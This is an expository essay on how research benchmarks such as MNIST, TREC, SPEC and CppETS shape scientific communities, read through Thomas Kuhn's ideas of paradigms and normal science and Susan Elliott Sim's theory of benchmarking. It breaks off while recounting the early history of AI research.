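# How benchmarks define and consolidate research communities

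## Benchmarks, and Kuhn's account of how research communities work

A research benchmark is a set of tasks, with a way of scoring them, that a community accepts as a standard test for comparing its methods. Benchmarks are most prominent in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples, but biologists, meteorologists and sociologists use them too. Researchers often also use them to judge whether a field is making progress. According to several theories, a benchmark also shapes its community by determining what members count as a problem and whose results they take seriously. Some of these theories use the vocabulary of the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, whose account of how sciences mature and change predates almost every benchmark now in use.

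### What makes a test a benchmark

MNIST is a small, famous example. The task is to identify the handwritten digit, from 0 to 9, in an image of 28 by 28 pixels. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, Burges, Cortes and LeCun built the collection from older images belonging to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it first appeared in a 1998 paper on reading documents by machine. The usual version has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A program learns from the training images, which come with the right answers, and then has to name the digits in the test images, which it has not seen before. Its error rate is the fraction of test images it misreads.

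Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish four parts of a machine-learning benchmark: a problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a scoring rule, and a leaderboard that publicly ranks methods by score. The best score so far is the "state of the art". For several years LeCun kept MNIST's leaderboard on a personal website. In February 1999 the simplest method on it, a linear classifier, misclassified 12 per cent of the test images, or about 1,200. A method that compares each new image with the most similar ones in the training set misclassified 5 per cent. The best entry, a combination of neural networks, misclassified 0.7 per cent, or about 70 images. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy, which leaves some 13 mistakes, too few to tell good methods apart.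 Researchers call this saturation.

A laboratory can design the tasks and scoring of its own test as carefully as those of a shared benchmark, but other groups will have trouble using the results. Suppose one group reports that its program reads 97 per cent of digits correctly and another reports 95, each on images it collected itself. Nobody can say which program is better, because the second group may simply have had messier handwriting in its images. In the 1980s David Aha, then a doctoral student, began to assemble a public store of datasets at UCI. The computer scientist Pat Langley recalled that researchers took to it quickly, partly because they could compare their results with earlier findings on the same tasks.

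A test becomes a benchmark partly because other people accept it, and quality alone does not guarantee that they will. The US Postal Service had released a harder set of handwritten digits before MNIST existed. MNIST's test set originally had 60,000 images, but researchers settled on 10,000 of them, which became the standard only because everybody used them. The other 50,000 were lost for years.

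The people who assemble a benchmark also make choices that affect what its scores mean. In the original government data, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting the images again. They had good reason, because a test score is a sound estimate of future performance only if, among other conditions, the test cases come from the same population as the future ones. Even then, the score supports only a conclusion about further digits from that population. To draw a conclusion about reading handwriting in general, let alone about vision, a researcher needs further assumptions and some evidence for them, as Freiesleben and Zezulka stress.

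Such tests came into wide use in good part because many governments and companies in the 1980s hesitated to fund artificial intelligence research, which had often promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, responded by commissioning shared speech datasets and grading his speech recognition programme on them. Kenneth Ward Church recalled researchers who at first objected to being tested twice a year and ended up testing themselves every hour. He may have been exaggerating, but he was describing a change in the working habits of a research group, and such habits were Kuhn's subject.

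### From rival schools to a paradigm

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) took a doctorate in physics at Harvard before moving into the history of science. His best-known book, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), describes what a field looks like before its members agree on fundamentals. One example is the study of light, where no single view was generally accepted until the end of the seventeenth century. One school took light to be particles streaming from bodies, another took it to be a modification of the medium between the body and the eye, and others explained it partly by something the eye gave off. Each school emphasised its favourite phenomena and explained the rest with improvised additions. Because they shared no common body of belief, writers felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and in their books they argued with other schools as much as they examined nature.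 Kuhn accepted that these people were scientists, but he thought that together they produced "something less than science".

Kuhn's fuller example is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many theories as important experimenters. Some experimenters treated attraction and charging by friction as basic and explained repulsion as mechanical rebound. Others thought of electricity as a fluid and focused on conduction, but had difficulty explaining attraction and repulsion. Without a shared theory, people could not even tell which facts mattered. Almost none of the early descriptions mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it, because the effect looked mechanical. The fluid theory fitted the known evidence rather badly, but it led its supporters to try to bottle the fluid, and so to arrive in the 1740s at the Leyden jar, an early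 device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did most to win over the next generation, although his theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies.

Kuhn called an achievement like Franklin's a paradigm. It has to be striking enough to draw people away from competing approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Once electricians had one, they could stop arguing over first principles, pick out a few phenomena and build special equipment to study them. Those who held out found themselves outside the profession. Franklin reported that Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil. Specialist journals, societies and short papers that only colleagues can follow usually appear at about the same time as a paradigm. Kuhn exempted medicine, technology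 and law from this remark about institutions, on the ground that they exist mainly to meet an outside need. The exemption matters for benchmarks because much of the research that relies on them is engineering.

Researchers who agree in this way can still have disputes. From 1759 electricians divided over whether there was one electric fluid or two, but they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both camps kept benefiting from Franklin's theory. Kuhn wrote that periods before a paradigm are full of argument about proper methods and what counts as a solution, but that these arguments "serve rather to define schools than to produce agreement".

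### Puzzles, anomalies and crisis

Kuhn called research within a paradigm normal science, and most scientists do little else in their careers. They make more exact measurements of the quantities that the paradigm's theory makes important, bring its predictions closer to observation, and work out its consequences for new cases. For example, Newton's theory implied that the gravitational force between two unit masses a unit distance apart is the same everywhere. Experimenters took about a century to build apparatus that could measure this force. Cavendish measured it in the 1790s, and others kept improving on his measurement.

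Kuhn compared this work to solving puzzles, which are assumed to have a solution and have rules about what counts as one. Someone who arranges jigsaw pieces into an attractive picture of their own has not solved the jigsaw. Even an important problem, such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, may not be a puzzle, because it may have no solution. A paradigm gives a community a way to choose problems that it can expect to solve, and the community tends to dismiss the rest as metaphysics or as the concern of another discipline. Kuhn saw that this can cut scientists off from socially important questions that they cannot put in puzzle form. But he held that the restriction was essential, because it makes people study a small part of nature in a depth they would otherwise never attempt.

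When a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory. For sixty years after Newton's first attempt, calculations from his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes nearest the earth. People occasionally proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took the idea seriously. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics and the law could stand.

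The philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that scientists should always try to refute their theories, found this picture alarming and described Kuhn's normal scientist as "a victim of indoctrination". Samuel Schindler, in *Normal Science*, answers that commitment to a paradigm is reasonable as long as it has a record of success and there is no better alternative. He adds that Kuhn's book never describes normal science as dogmatic. Kuhn did use the word "dogma" in the title of "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", his contribution to a 1961 symposium, but Schindler takes the passages that sound this way to be about the education of students. Ian Hacking makes a different criticism in his introductory essay to the 2012 edition of Kuhn's book, arguing that Kuhn cared most about theory and so overlooked how much novelty normal science produces in its experiments and instruments.

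An anomaly is a result that goes against what the paradigm has led scientists to expect. In 1895, during a routine study of cathode rays, Roentgen noticed a screen glowing when it should not have, and seven weeks later he had identified X-rays. Kuhn thought strict normal science was good at turning up such surprises because only someone who knows precisely what to expect can notice them. Most anomalies cause no alarm. Astronomers long knew, for example, that Mercury did not move quite as Newton's theory required, and they set the matter aside.

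Sometimes an important anomaly resists the field's best researchers, and they lose confidence in their paradigm. Kuhn called this a crisis. One symptom is that versions of the theory multiply. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory, according to which burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, as there were chemists studying gases. Astronomers before Copernicus, who worked with Ptolemy's earth-centred system, found that an error they corrected in one place was likely to show up in another. Sometimes normal science eventually resolves the anomaly, or the community leaves it for a later generation. Otherwise a new paradigm replaces the old one, which Kuhn called a revolution. He insisted that scientists do not abandon a paradigm because of contrary evidence alone, but only when they have another to take up. In a 1969 Postscript for the second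 edition, he wrote that a revolution can be very small, in a community that might number fewer than twenty-five people, and conceded that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but is not strictly required.

### The two senses of "paradigm"

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in too many ways in the first edition. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic critic, found twenty-one uses according to Hacking, and at least twenty-two according to Kuhn. In the Postscript, Kuhn reduced them to two.

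In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a specialist community share that explains why they understand one another and mostly agree in their professional judgements. Kuhn proposed calling this the "disciplinary matrix" and described its main components. Members share formulas they use without question, such as *f = ma*, and models, such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls in random motion. They also share values, such as a preference for accurate and ideally quantitative predictions, though two people may apply the same value differently. The last component is the exemplar, which is a paradigm in the narrow sense. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem of the kind students meet in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, and researchers continue to meet in journals.

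Kuhn thought the exemplar the most novel and least understood idea in the book. Philosophers had generally supposed that a student first learns a theory and then does exercises to get practice in applying it. On his account, students find out what the theory says about the world by doing the exercises. Newton's law *f = ma*, force equals mass times acceleration, does not by itself tell a student what to write down. For a body in free fall it becomes

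*mg = m d²s/dt²*

where *s* is the distance fallen, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. For a simple pendulum of length *l*, hanging at an angle *θ* from the vertical, it becomes

*mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²*

and for a gyroscope it takes a form in which the original is hard to recognise at all. Students regularly report that they understood a chapter perfectly and could not do the problems at the end of it. They get past the difficulty when they come to see a new problem as like one they have already solved.

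Kuhn's historical illustration begins with Galileo, who found that a ball rolling down a slope gains just enough speed to climb back to its starting height on a second slope of any steepness. A pendulum bob also swings up to the height it started from. Galileo learned to see these as one situation, in which the slope or the string only guides a body that falls and rises again. (Ignoring friction and the ball's spin, a fall through a height *h* gives a speed of √(2*gh*) whatever the path.) Huygens then took up a harder case, a pendulum whose weight is spread along its length, so that the parts near the pivot would swing faster than the rest if they were free. He imagined the body as many of Galileo's point pendulums tied together, and asked what would happen if the ties were released in mid-swing. Each point would rise separately, but their common centre of gravity could climb only to the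 height from which it had begun to fall. Daniel Bernoulli later treated water leaving a tank through a hole in the same way, particle by particle, and obtained the speed of the jet.

All of these solutions use one law, which physicists of the period stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn remarked that this sentence is nearly useless on its own, because a person who has never worked the problems doesn't know which things in nature to count as descents and ascents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar gives scientists who have absorbed it new puzzles, ways of attacking them, and a standard for judging proposed solutions. A benchmark seems to offer at least some of this too, though whether that makes it an exemplar is disputed.

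### Incommensurability

Because scientists learn their terms together with their exemplars, people who trained on different exemplars can use the same word differently. An investigator once asked an eminent chemist and a distinguished physicist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum. When differences of this kind separate two rival paradigms, Kuhn called them incommensurable. There is no neutral language in which to state both theories, and no procedure obliges every competent judge to choose the same one, because people who all value accuracy and simplicity may weigh them differently. In his chapter on the necessity of revolutions, Kuhn wrote that each side uses its own paradigm to argue for that paradigm, so it can persuade the other side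 but cannot compel it. He thought the two sides could still learn each other's language, as translators do, and that most of the community comes round as the arguments accumulate. He rejected many critics' reading that the two sides cannot talk or that they choose without reasons. A benchmark score looks like the common measure that rival paradigms lack, and much of the later argument about benchmarks is about whether it is one.

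Kuhn worked out this pattern for the natural sciences. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's guide to the book stresses that he did not expect to find it in the social sciences or the humanities, so applying his terms to software research stretches them. There are nonetheless four views of what benchmarks do to research communities. One, from software engineering, is that a benchmark puts a community's paradigm into practice. A second is that a benchmark substitutes for the agreement a field lacks, so that people who share no theory can still advance together by accepting the same score. A third is that a benchmark may be only shared equipment, which groups with different aims can use while agreeing on very little. The fourth and most critical view is that benchmarks narrow the questions a community asks.

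## The view that a benchmark puts a community's paradigm into practice

In the 1990s some software engineering researchers complained that their colleagues seldom tested what they proposed. Tichy (1998), in *Should Computer Scientists Experiment More?*, examined a random sample of papers that the ACM, a computing society, published in 1993, and reported that 40 per cent of those whose claims needed empirical support had none. The share was 50 per cent in software journals and 15 per cent in a journal of optical engineering.

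Tichy recommended benchmarks as a remedy because several laboratories can share the work of building one and then run it repeatedly at moderate cost. Tichy counted eleven areas that had already used them successfully, including speech understanding, data compression and robotics. In many of these, Tichy wrote, benchmarks had caused "a sudden blossoming of the area" because they made it easy to spot promising approaches and drop poor ones. Tichy gave no figures to support this, although the article is about untested claims.

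In *Using Benchmarking to Advance Research*, Sim, Easterbrook and Holt (2003) set out to explain the blossoming that Tichy had described. Susan Elliott Sim was then completing a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, *A theory of benchmarking with applications to software reverse engineering*. They were more cautious than Tichy, writing that rapid technical progress and community building frequently accompany the creation and wide use of a benchmark. They challenged software engineers to become more scientific and more cohesive by defining benchmarks together.

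### The three components of a benchmark

In *Benchmarking*, a talk to researchers who study how software changes over time, Sim divided a benchmark into three components. The motivating comparison states what people want to compare and why the comparison matters. The task sample is a set of problems typical of those an end user meets. The performance measures score how well a tool suits its purpose. A person or a machine can do the scoring, and the result need not be a number. Freiesleben and Zezulka's four-part description of machine-learning benchmarks starts with the problem instead of the reason for comparing, and it includes a leaderboard, which Sim's does not.

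One of Sim's models was the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual meeting at which research groups test their search programs. The motivating comparison in its "ad hoc" task was how well a program serves an experienced searcher. Prechelt's university lecture *Benchmarking* describes the task sample and performance measures. The task sample was a collection of news articles, 740,000 in 1992 and 1.5 million by 1998, with 50 new search topics each year. The performance measures were precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that are returned. If a program returns 100 documents, 47 of them relevant, its precision is 0.47. If the collection holds 94 relevant documents, the program's recall is 0.5.

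Calculating recall requires knowing how many relevant documents there are, but nobody could read 1.5 million articles for every topic. So the TREC organisers pooled the top 100 results from each of a group of programs. In one example from 1999, the results from 71 programs contained 1,736 different documents, and assessors judged 94 of these relevant. The organisers treated every other article in the collection as irrelevant, including any relevant ones that the pool had missed. Recall at TREC therefore depended partly on a convention that the participants accepted.

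Sim also distinguished benchmarks from things that people might mistake for them, such as a single laboratory's own test. A case study that many people reuse is at most a precursor to a benchmark. A benchmark also differs from an experiment because it usually tests no hypothesis and leaves important factors uncontrolled, such as who uses each tool. Like an experiment, it allows direct comparison and replication, but Sim considered it unsuitable for building theories that explain the results.

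### What it means to operationalise a paradigm

Sim used "paradigm" in roughly Kuhn's broad sense, to mean all the information a person needs to function in a discipline, including its technical facts and implicit rules of conduct. On this view, a community creates its paradigm by consensus, and scientific progress consists of technical facts plus community consensus. Sim wrote that a benchmark "operationalizes a paradigm" because it turns something abstract into a concrete guide for action.

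SPEC CPU2000, a test of computer processors and another of Sim's models, is a good illustration. A consortium of hardware and software companies chose real programs that have many users, make heavy demands on the hardware and differ from one another. They gave a reference machine a score of 100 and measured other computers against it. A computer's overall score is the geometric mean of its scores on the *n* programs:

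*score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)*

A computer that scores 150 on each of two programs gets 150 overall, while one that scores 100 and 200 gets only 141, even though its ordinary average is the same. SPEC's formula rewards steady performance across programs, and anyone who reports a SPEC score accepts that preference, whether or not they have thought about it.

Sim had choices like these in mind when remarking that including or excluding something is a statement of values, and that discussions about it tend to be emotional. Tichy had noticed the same quarrels, and regarded the composition of a benchmark as its weakest part because it is subjective, whereas a sceptic can check everything else if the makers document it properly. Sim thought the quarrels were useful, because people who have to agree on a technical evaluation come to understand the underlying problem better, including their own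 assumptions about it. Prechelt, summarising the 2003 paper for students, adds that benchmarks force "the dirty details into the open" and make flaws hard to hide.

Sim's main claim about the process is that "knowledge and consensus move in lock-step". This seems to mean that a community that knows little about its tools can agree only on a crude test, but running that test teaches members something, and they can then agree on a better one. If knowledge advances faster than consensus, the result is an excellent test that only one laboratory uses, and if consensus advances faster, everybody accepts a test of the wrong thing.

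### When a community is ready, and how it should proceed

Sim named three prerequisites for benchmarking, with signs by which a community can tell whether it meets them.

| Prerequisite | Signs |
|---|---|
| A minimum level of maturity | Approaches and implementations have multiplied; people recognise the area as a separate one; researchers regard themselves as members of its community |
| An ethos of collaboration | Research networks; seminars, workshops and meetings; standards for data, files, reports and papers |
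| A tradition of comparison | Accepted research strategies, especially for validating results; evidence of them in the literature; common examples |

A community that shows all these signs has already consolidated a good deal, so the theory gives no reason to expect a benchmark to create a community among people who don't already form one. Prechelt concludes that "immature fields cannot agree on benchmarks". Some software researchers wanted benchmarks well before this stage. Pugh (2001) wrote that software design researchers had no adequate consensus on how to evaluate their research, which made it hard to publish or fund and drove researchers to other topics. He asked for benchmarks, challenge problems and at least a partial consensus so that evaluation could begin.

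Sim advised that once a community is ready, a few champions should lead, supported by laboratory work, and give everyone else many chances to take part and comment. They should begin with a motivating comparison and a task sample, which Sim together called an "exemplar", though not in Kuhn's sense. Members try their tools on it to learn about one another's work. Sim left performance measures until later because measuring often ends up defining the thing people measure, so they should first decide what that thing is. The measures may be "rough and ready", such as human judgements. Researchers then use the benchmark in publications and promote it outside their network.

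Sim expected this process to bring stronger agreement on research goals, more collaboration between laboratories, stricter validation, a quicker spread of good ideas and faster technical progress. Sim attributed these benefits far more to the process than to the finished test. If that is right, a community that is given a good benchmark, for instance by a funder, should gain less than one that develops a mediocre benchmark through its own debate.

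### Six teams and a drawing program

The case study came from Sim's own field, software reverse engineering, which means working out how an existing program is organised, mostly from its source code. Companies and universities built many tools for this during the 1990s, but few caught on in industry. Sim and Storey (2000) called the published evaluations "ad hoc at best" in *A Structured Demonstration of Program Comprehension Tools*. Still, a few researchers had compared tools, and one, Chikofsky, had invited others to analyse the same election software, so the field had begun to develop a tradition of comparison.

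In 1999 Sim and Storey invited tool builders to CASCON, an annual Canadian software conference, to spend a day working on the same unfamiliar program. The program was xfig, a drawing tool with about 50,000 lines of C code. Five teams, two from IBM and three from Canadian universities, brought their own tools. A sixth, Red Hack, used only standard Unix programs such as text editors and the search command grep. In the organisers' scenario, xfig's developers had left for a start-up, and the teams had to rescue the program under a new manager.

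The teams had from nine until five. Each had to document how the code was organised and judge how well it was designed. They also had to say how they would make at least one of three changes from xfig's to-do list: rearranging a menu, adding a new way to draw arcs, and fixing a crash. Observers with experience as software developers sat with three of the teams as apprentices, to find out whether the tools would be useful in ordinary work.

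The organisers did not want a winner, and it would have been hard to name one. One IBM team could not do the tasks because its tool handled only C++. The team and the organisers learned that day that a valid C program is not always a valid C++ program. The other five teams agreed about how to change the menu but disagreed about the code. When asked how many GOTO statements (which make a program jump to another line) it contained, three teams counted five, one counted four and one counted three. The University of Waterloo's team concluded that xfig's subsystems depended heavily on one another, and the remaining IBM team concluded the opposite. Only Red Hack traced the crash to its cause. The team first found ways to stop the crash without understanding why they worked, then took apart the next release of xfig and discovered that a variable should have been 17 instead of 55.

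Two tools drew diagrams of a program's structure, and their teams did better on documentation but turned to other tools for the changes. Two others were built for searching, which suited the changes, but their observers missed having an overall picture. Sim and Storey, the organisers, concluded that these kinds of tool complement each other and that the field needed a standard way for tools to exchange data. They had also hoped that people would be willing to adopt the tools, and the observer with the IBM search tool said he would recommend it to his own team.

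The organisers neither encouraged nor forbade cooperation, and they had not anticipated the event's effect on the participants. The teams were competitive at first, but began to work together when they realised that they were having similar problems, and there was a lot of laughter about the day's struggles during the presentations. But the teams did not compare their results, and comparison is the purpose of a benchmark on Sim's definition. The evidence of community building is also only the organisers' impression of a three-day event. The organisers admitted that they had skipped a pilot test, which would have shown that they needed a harder task to tell the teams apart.

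After the event, the University of Victoria team published its experience as *Analyzing xfig using the Rigi tool suite* (2000), and Sim and Storey (2000) joined colleagues on a conference panel that discussed developing such "guinea pig" systems for evaluating software tools.

### A test suite for C++ extractors

Parsing had caused the most trouble on the day. Most tools have to work out the grammatical structure of source code before they can do anything with it, and several teams spent hours modifying their parsers or scripts to accept xfig. Sim and Storey therefore planned a second demonstration about parsing. The work led to the C++ Extractor Test Suite, or CppETS (pronounced "see-pets"). An extractor reads source code and records facts about it for other tools to use, such as which functions it contains and which functions call which.

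Sim, Holt and Easterbrook (2002), in *On using a benchmark to evaluate C++ extractors*, describe CppETS 1.0 as a series of "test buckets", each containing small C++ programs and questions about them. The suite rates an extractor's accuracy and its robustness, roughly its ability to cope with irregular code. Four teams each ran an extractor on the suite and reported the results at a workshop. They found that the results matched their experience of the tools, and the participants judged the suite an important contribution to developing and testing extractors.

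In *Results of Running Acacia on the Parser Test Suite*, Michael Godfrey (2001) of the University of Waterloo reports the answers that Acacia, an extractor from AT&T, gave to each question. One question requires the extractor to distinguish several variables named "depth" in the same program. Acacia identified a global variable and a class variable and correctly listed the lines that use each, but it missed the others because it does not record function parameters or variables inside functions. It crashed on a group of examples that use templates, which let C++ code work with many types of data, and its developers agreed that this was a bug. Godfrey also found a fault in how Acacia records the creation of objects, and corrected the test suite, in which one question contained a wrong name and another rested on what Godfrey took to be misconceptions about C++ inheritance.

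These exchanges are the best evidence in this case for Sim's claim that the benefit comes from the process of benchmarking. One user found bugs in a tool and mistakes in the test by working through the questions, without needing a final score. The exchanges are much weaker evidence on whether CppETS was a good measure. Participants found that the results matched their experience, which is mildly reassuring, but they would have found the same if the suite had merely repeated their existing opinions. In *Acacia and CppETS*, Godfrey (2002) thought it a good idea to survey the extractors, but described the suite as "not systematic in its approach" and asked whether it should be more like compiler test suites.

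The circle around CppETS was also small. The University of Waterloo's *CPPX* page lists Holt, a co-author of CppETS, as a member of the project behind cppx, one of the four extractors in the workshop. Godfrey belonged to the same research group. Outside that group, *An XML-Based Lightweight C++ Fact Extractor* (Collard, Kagdi and Maletic, 2003) compared a new extractor with heavier ones on "a fact extractor benchmark", very probably CppETS. Wu and Holt's *A Program Extractor Suite for C and C++* offered four complementary extractors, with advice on choosing the right one for the job, rather than settling on a single best tool.

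### What can go wrong

Sim acknowledged several dangers of benchmarking. Benchmarks cost a lot to develop and maintain. Competitors may subvert them or turn them into advertising, in what Sim called "benchmarketing" wars. Researchers may overfit, tuning a system to the test so that its score rises while its general performance suffers. Sim also warned of "non-independent probabilistic results", presumably because everybody works on the same sample, so any quirk in it affects all their results. A community may commit to a benchmark too early, and a benchmark may close off other lines of research, though Sim described this effect as temporary.

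Some of Sim's model benchmarks had defences against overfitting. TREC changed its 50 topics every year, and its organisers dropped the ad hoc task after 1999 because performance had levelled off. Prechelt comments that the benchmark had done its job. SPEC has replaced its set of programs several times. Engineers from competing companies meet for several days at "benchathons" to resolve problems with the next version. Prechelt thinks they seldom push programs that favour their own employer, partly because they value technical merit and partly because nobody can predict which program will suit a machine that does not yet exist.

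Committing too early is harder to guard against. Sim's prerequisites and the advice to postpone performance measures should both help. But the prerequisites mostly describe how established, sociable and experienced a community is. A community could hold regular workshops and share a stock of examples while still misunderstanding what it wants to measure. Sim's argument also depends heavily on the word "temporarily". A line of research that nobody pursues for some years may lose its specialists and its funding, and Sim gives no example in the talk of a field that reopened one.

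### How far the seven cases support the theory

Sim developed the theory from personal experience and from a study of successful benchmarks, looking for what they had in common. There were seven of them:

- the TREC ad hoc task
- TPC-A, which rates database systems by cost effectiveness
- SPEC CPU2000
- the Calgary and Canterbury corpora, two collections of files for testing data compression
- the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked
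- the xfig demonstration
- CppETS

Researchers cannot learn from this method why the benchmarks succeeded, because the list contains no failures for comparison. All seven may have had champions and regular workshops, but if most failed benchmarks had them too, champions and workshops would not explain why the seven succeeded.

Sim helped build the last two, and Easterbrook and Holt helped build the last. These two cases helped to suggest the theory, so they cannot also confirm it, and it is doubtful that either was a success yet. Sim defines a standard as a test that a community has accepted. In 2002, Sim and colleagues called CppETS a prototype and wrote that making it "a widely-accepted benchmark" would take further technical improvements and collaboration with the broader community.

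Three of the other five have plausible rival explanations, because buyers and sponsors give people reasons to use a test whether or not they share a paradigm. *Emerging trends evaluating general purpose foundation models*, which draws on a talk by John Mashey about the lessons of SPEC, attributes SPEC's influence to the importance of the commercial question it answers, which is what processor to choose. Prechelt likewise separates commercial benchmarks, which reflect a mainstream, from scientific ones, which put a paradigm into practice. A test that rates databases by cost effectiveness is also of obvious use to buyers. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* reports that the US standards agency NIST ran TREC with money from DARPA.

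Sim's prerequisites also make it hard to tell whether benchmarks cause progress. A community has to be growing, meeting and comparing results before it starts on a benchmark, so it might have kept making rapid progress without one. Testing this would require comparing equally ready communities, some with a benchmark and some without.

Research on software evolution, the study of how programs change over time, comes closest to a case of this kind. In *Towards a Software Evolution Benchmark*, Demeyer, Mens and Wermelinger (2001) complained that many case studies used one small toy example chosen to favour the author's technique. They belonged to an international network whose members used very different methods, from logic to visualisation, and the network had concluded that it needed a benchmark to compare them. They proposed a set of shared cases that ranged from a teaching example with fewer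 than 20 classes, which simulated a computer network, to the web browser Mozilla. When they checked the cases against a list of characteristics, they found little design documentation, no embedded or distributed systems, and, for most cases, direct access only to the latest release. They asked colleagues whether they would consider validating their work on such a benchmark, and hoped the proposal would "launch a consensus building process". The proposed benchmark had tasks but no agreed scores, so it was an exemplar in Sim's sense.

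Sim gave an encouraging talk to a network in the same area. The network had champions, regular meetings and money for laboratory work, but Sim warned that a widely accepted benchmark takes many years and iterations. In May 2005, four years after the proposal, Mens (2005) still listed a commonly agreed benchmark among the field's needs.

A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that the field may not have been ready, since the complaint about toy examples suggests a weak tradition of comparison, or that four years may have been too short. But the theory as it stands is hard to refute. Unless somebody judges beforehand whether a community is ready and how long it should take to produce a benchmark, a defender can explain any failure by saying that the community was immature or needed more time.

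### What software engineers did with the idea

*Better Science Through Benchmarking*, Sim's abstract of a project for the US National Science Foundation, calls the theory "preliminary" and proposes to build more benchmarks in software engineering and collect data to validate it. It repeats the explanation that benchmarks and paradigms both emerge from consensus on technical results and on how members of the community should behave. It adds that researchers far from the main centres can download a benchmark, complete it in a reasonable time and so take part in leading research, a benefit the talk did not mention. The abstract describes planned work and reports no findings.

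In *Benchmarking as Empirical Standard in Software Engineering Research*, Hasselbring (2021) pointed out that the empirical standards issued by SIGSOFT, the ACM's group for software engineering, had no explicit checklist for benchmarking. Using tests of software performance and scalability as examples, Hasselbring related benchmarks to other empirical methods and discussed requirements that could form the basis of a checklist. Such a checklist would help authors and reviewers tell a sound benchmark from a poor one. This is a more modest aim than that of Sim and colleagues, whose 2003 challenge sought to make a whole discipline more cohesive through the work of defining benchmarks.

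Software engineers had by then adopted many benchmarks, with or without the checklist. *Benchmarks and Replicability in Software Engineering Research* (ISSTA 2024), the abstract of a keynote at a software testing conference, credits benchmarks with technological advances and scientific discoveries. It says that benchmarks, together with a push for more openness about data and tools, have made research faster and easier to reproduce and compare. It also mentions their "inherent trade-offs". The speaker had built and maintained Defects4J, a widely used collection of real bugs from Java programs, so this favourable assessment, like those of xfig and CppETS, comes from someone who made a benchmark.

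## The view that a benchmark replaces the agreement a field lacks

Sim expected benchmarks to come from communities that already agreed on a good deal. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe a field that adopted them because it lacked such agreement. Researchers in artificial intelligence had spent thirty years failing to agree on what intelligence was or how to study it. Their main funder then gave them a way to compare programs without settling those questions. On this view, a benchmark does some of what a paradigm does in Kuhn's account.

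Koch and Peterson drew on 45 long interviews, the Stanford archive of the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum, editorials in the field's general magazine, and recorded talks. They also counted publications, mostly as evidence for what happened after 2012. Many leading figures of the early decades had died, so they interviewed people who had earned doctorates in those figures' groups. For the period from 1986, they interviewed the DARPA and NIST officials who introduced the tests, and the industry researchers who invented or introduced the statistical methods that did well on them. They do not say whether they interviewed anyone who built the losing systems, so their account of the change may favour the winners.

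### Organic and formal evaluation

Three to five reviewers can decide whether a journal publishes a paper, but it takes years of other researchers using or ignoring the result to determine whether a field will rely on it. Koch and Peterson call this slower process organic evaluation. Nobody is in charge of it, and researchers weigh novelty, robustness, cost and many other values without a formula for combining them. New techniques spread unevenly because each laboratory has to get them working for itself.

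In formal evaluation, a central body picks one or a few values, standardises the procedure and gets a quick answer. Scientists can take years to judge a microbiologist's theory about a class of bacteria. But if doctors want to base a treatment on the theory, they need a clinical trial with a measure that everybody understands in advance. Most sciences use both formal evaluation and this slower kind, for different projects.

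Outsiders often find organic evaluation frustrating because they cannot tell whether a field is making progress. But whoever designs a formal measure takes over part of the field's right to judge its own work, so Koch and Peterson think that arguments about evaluation are often arguments about autonomy. A benchmark is a nearly pure case of formal evaluation, and in machine learning the value it measures is usually predictive accuracy. In Kuhn's problem of rival paradigms, supporters of each paradigm may share values but weigh them differently. That disagreement cannot arise in a community that counts only one value.

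### Thirty years of separate schools

Several people who would lead AI research for the next four decades met at a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They went on to found schools with different aims. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, at Carnegie Mellon, wanted programs to solve problems as people do, using rules of thumb to avoid checking every possibility. John McCarthy thought logical reasoning was the highest form of intelligence, and left MIT for Stanford to pursue it. Marvin Minsky, who stayed at MIT, expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working on separate problems. All four agreed that a thinking program should manipulate symbols. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, at Cornell, disagreed and built networks of simple artificial neurons called perceptrons.

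These schools had trouble settling their differences by experiment because they wanted different things from a theory. Some valued likeness to the brain, some likeness to the mind, and others simplicity or mathematical rigour. Neuroscience and psychology were too immature to check the likenesses properly. Computers were also too weak for realistic tests, so researchers demonstrated their methods on toy problems such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or a simulated world of blocks. These successes proved little, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially from puzzles to draughts to chess. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, called the belief that solving toy problems would lead to general intelligence the "fallacy of the first step".

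Even a mathematical proof did not permanently settle the dispute over neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that a perceptron cannot learn certain simple distinctions. It separates two classes with a straight line, or the equivalent in more dimensions, so it cannot learn to answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Interest in neural networks collapsed. But the proof did not cover networks with intermediate layers of neurons, and interest revived in the 1980s once researchers had a good way to train such networks.

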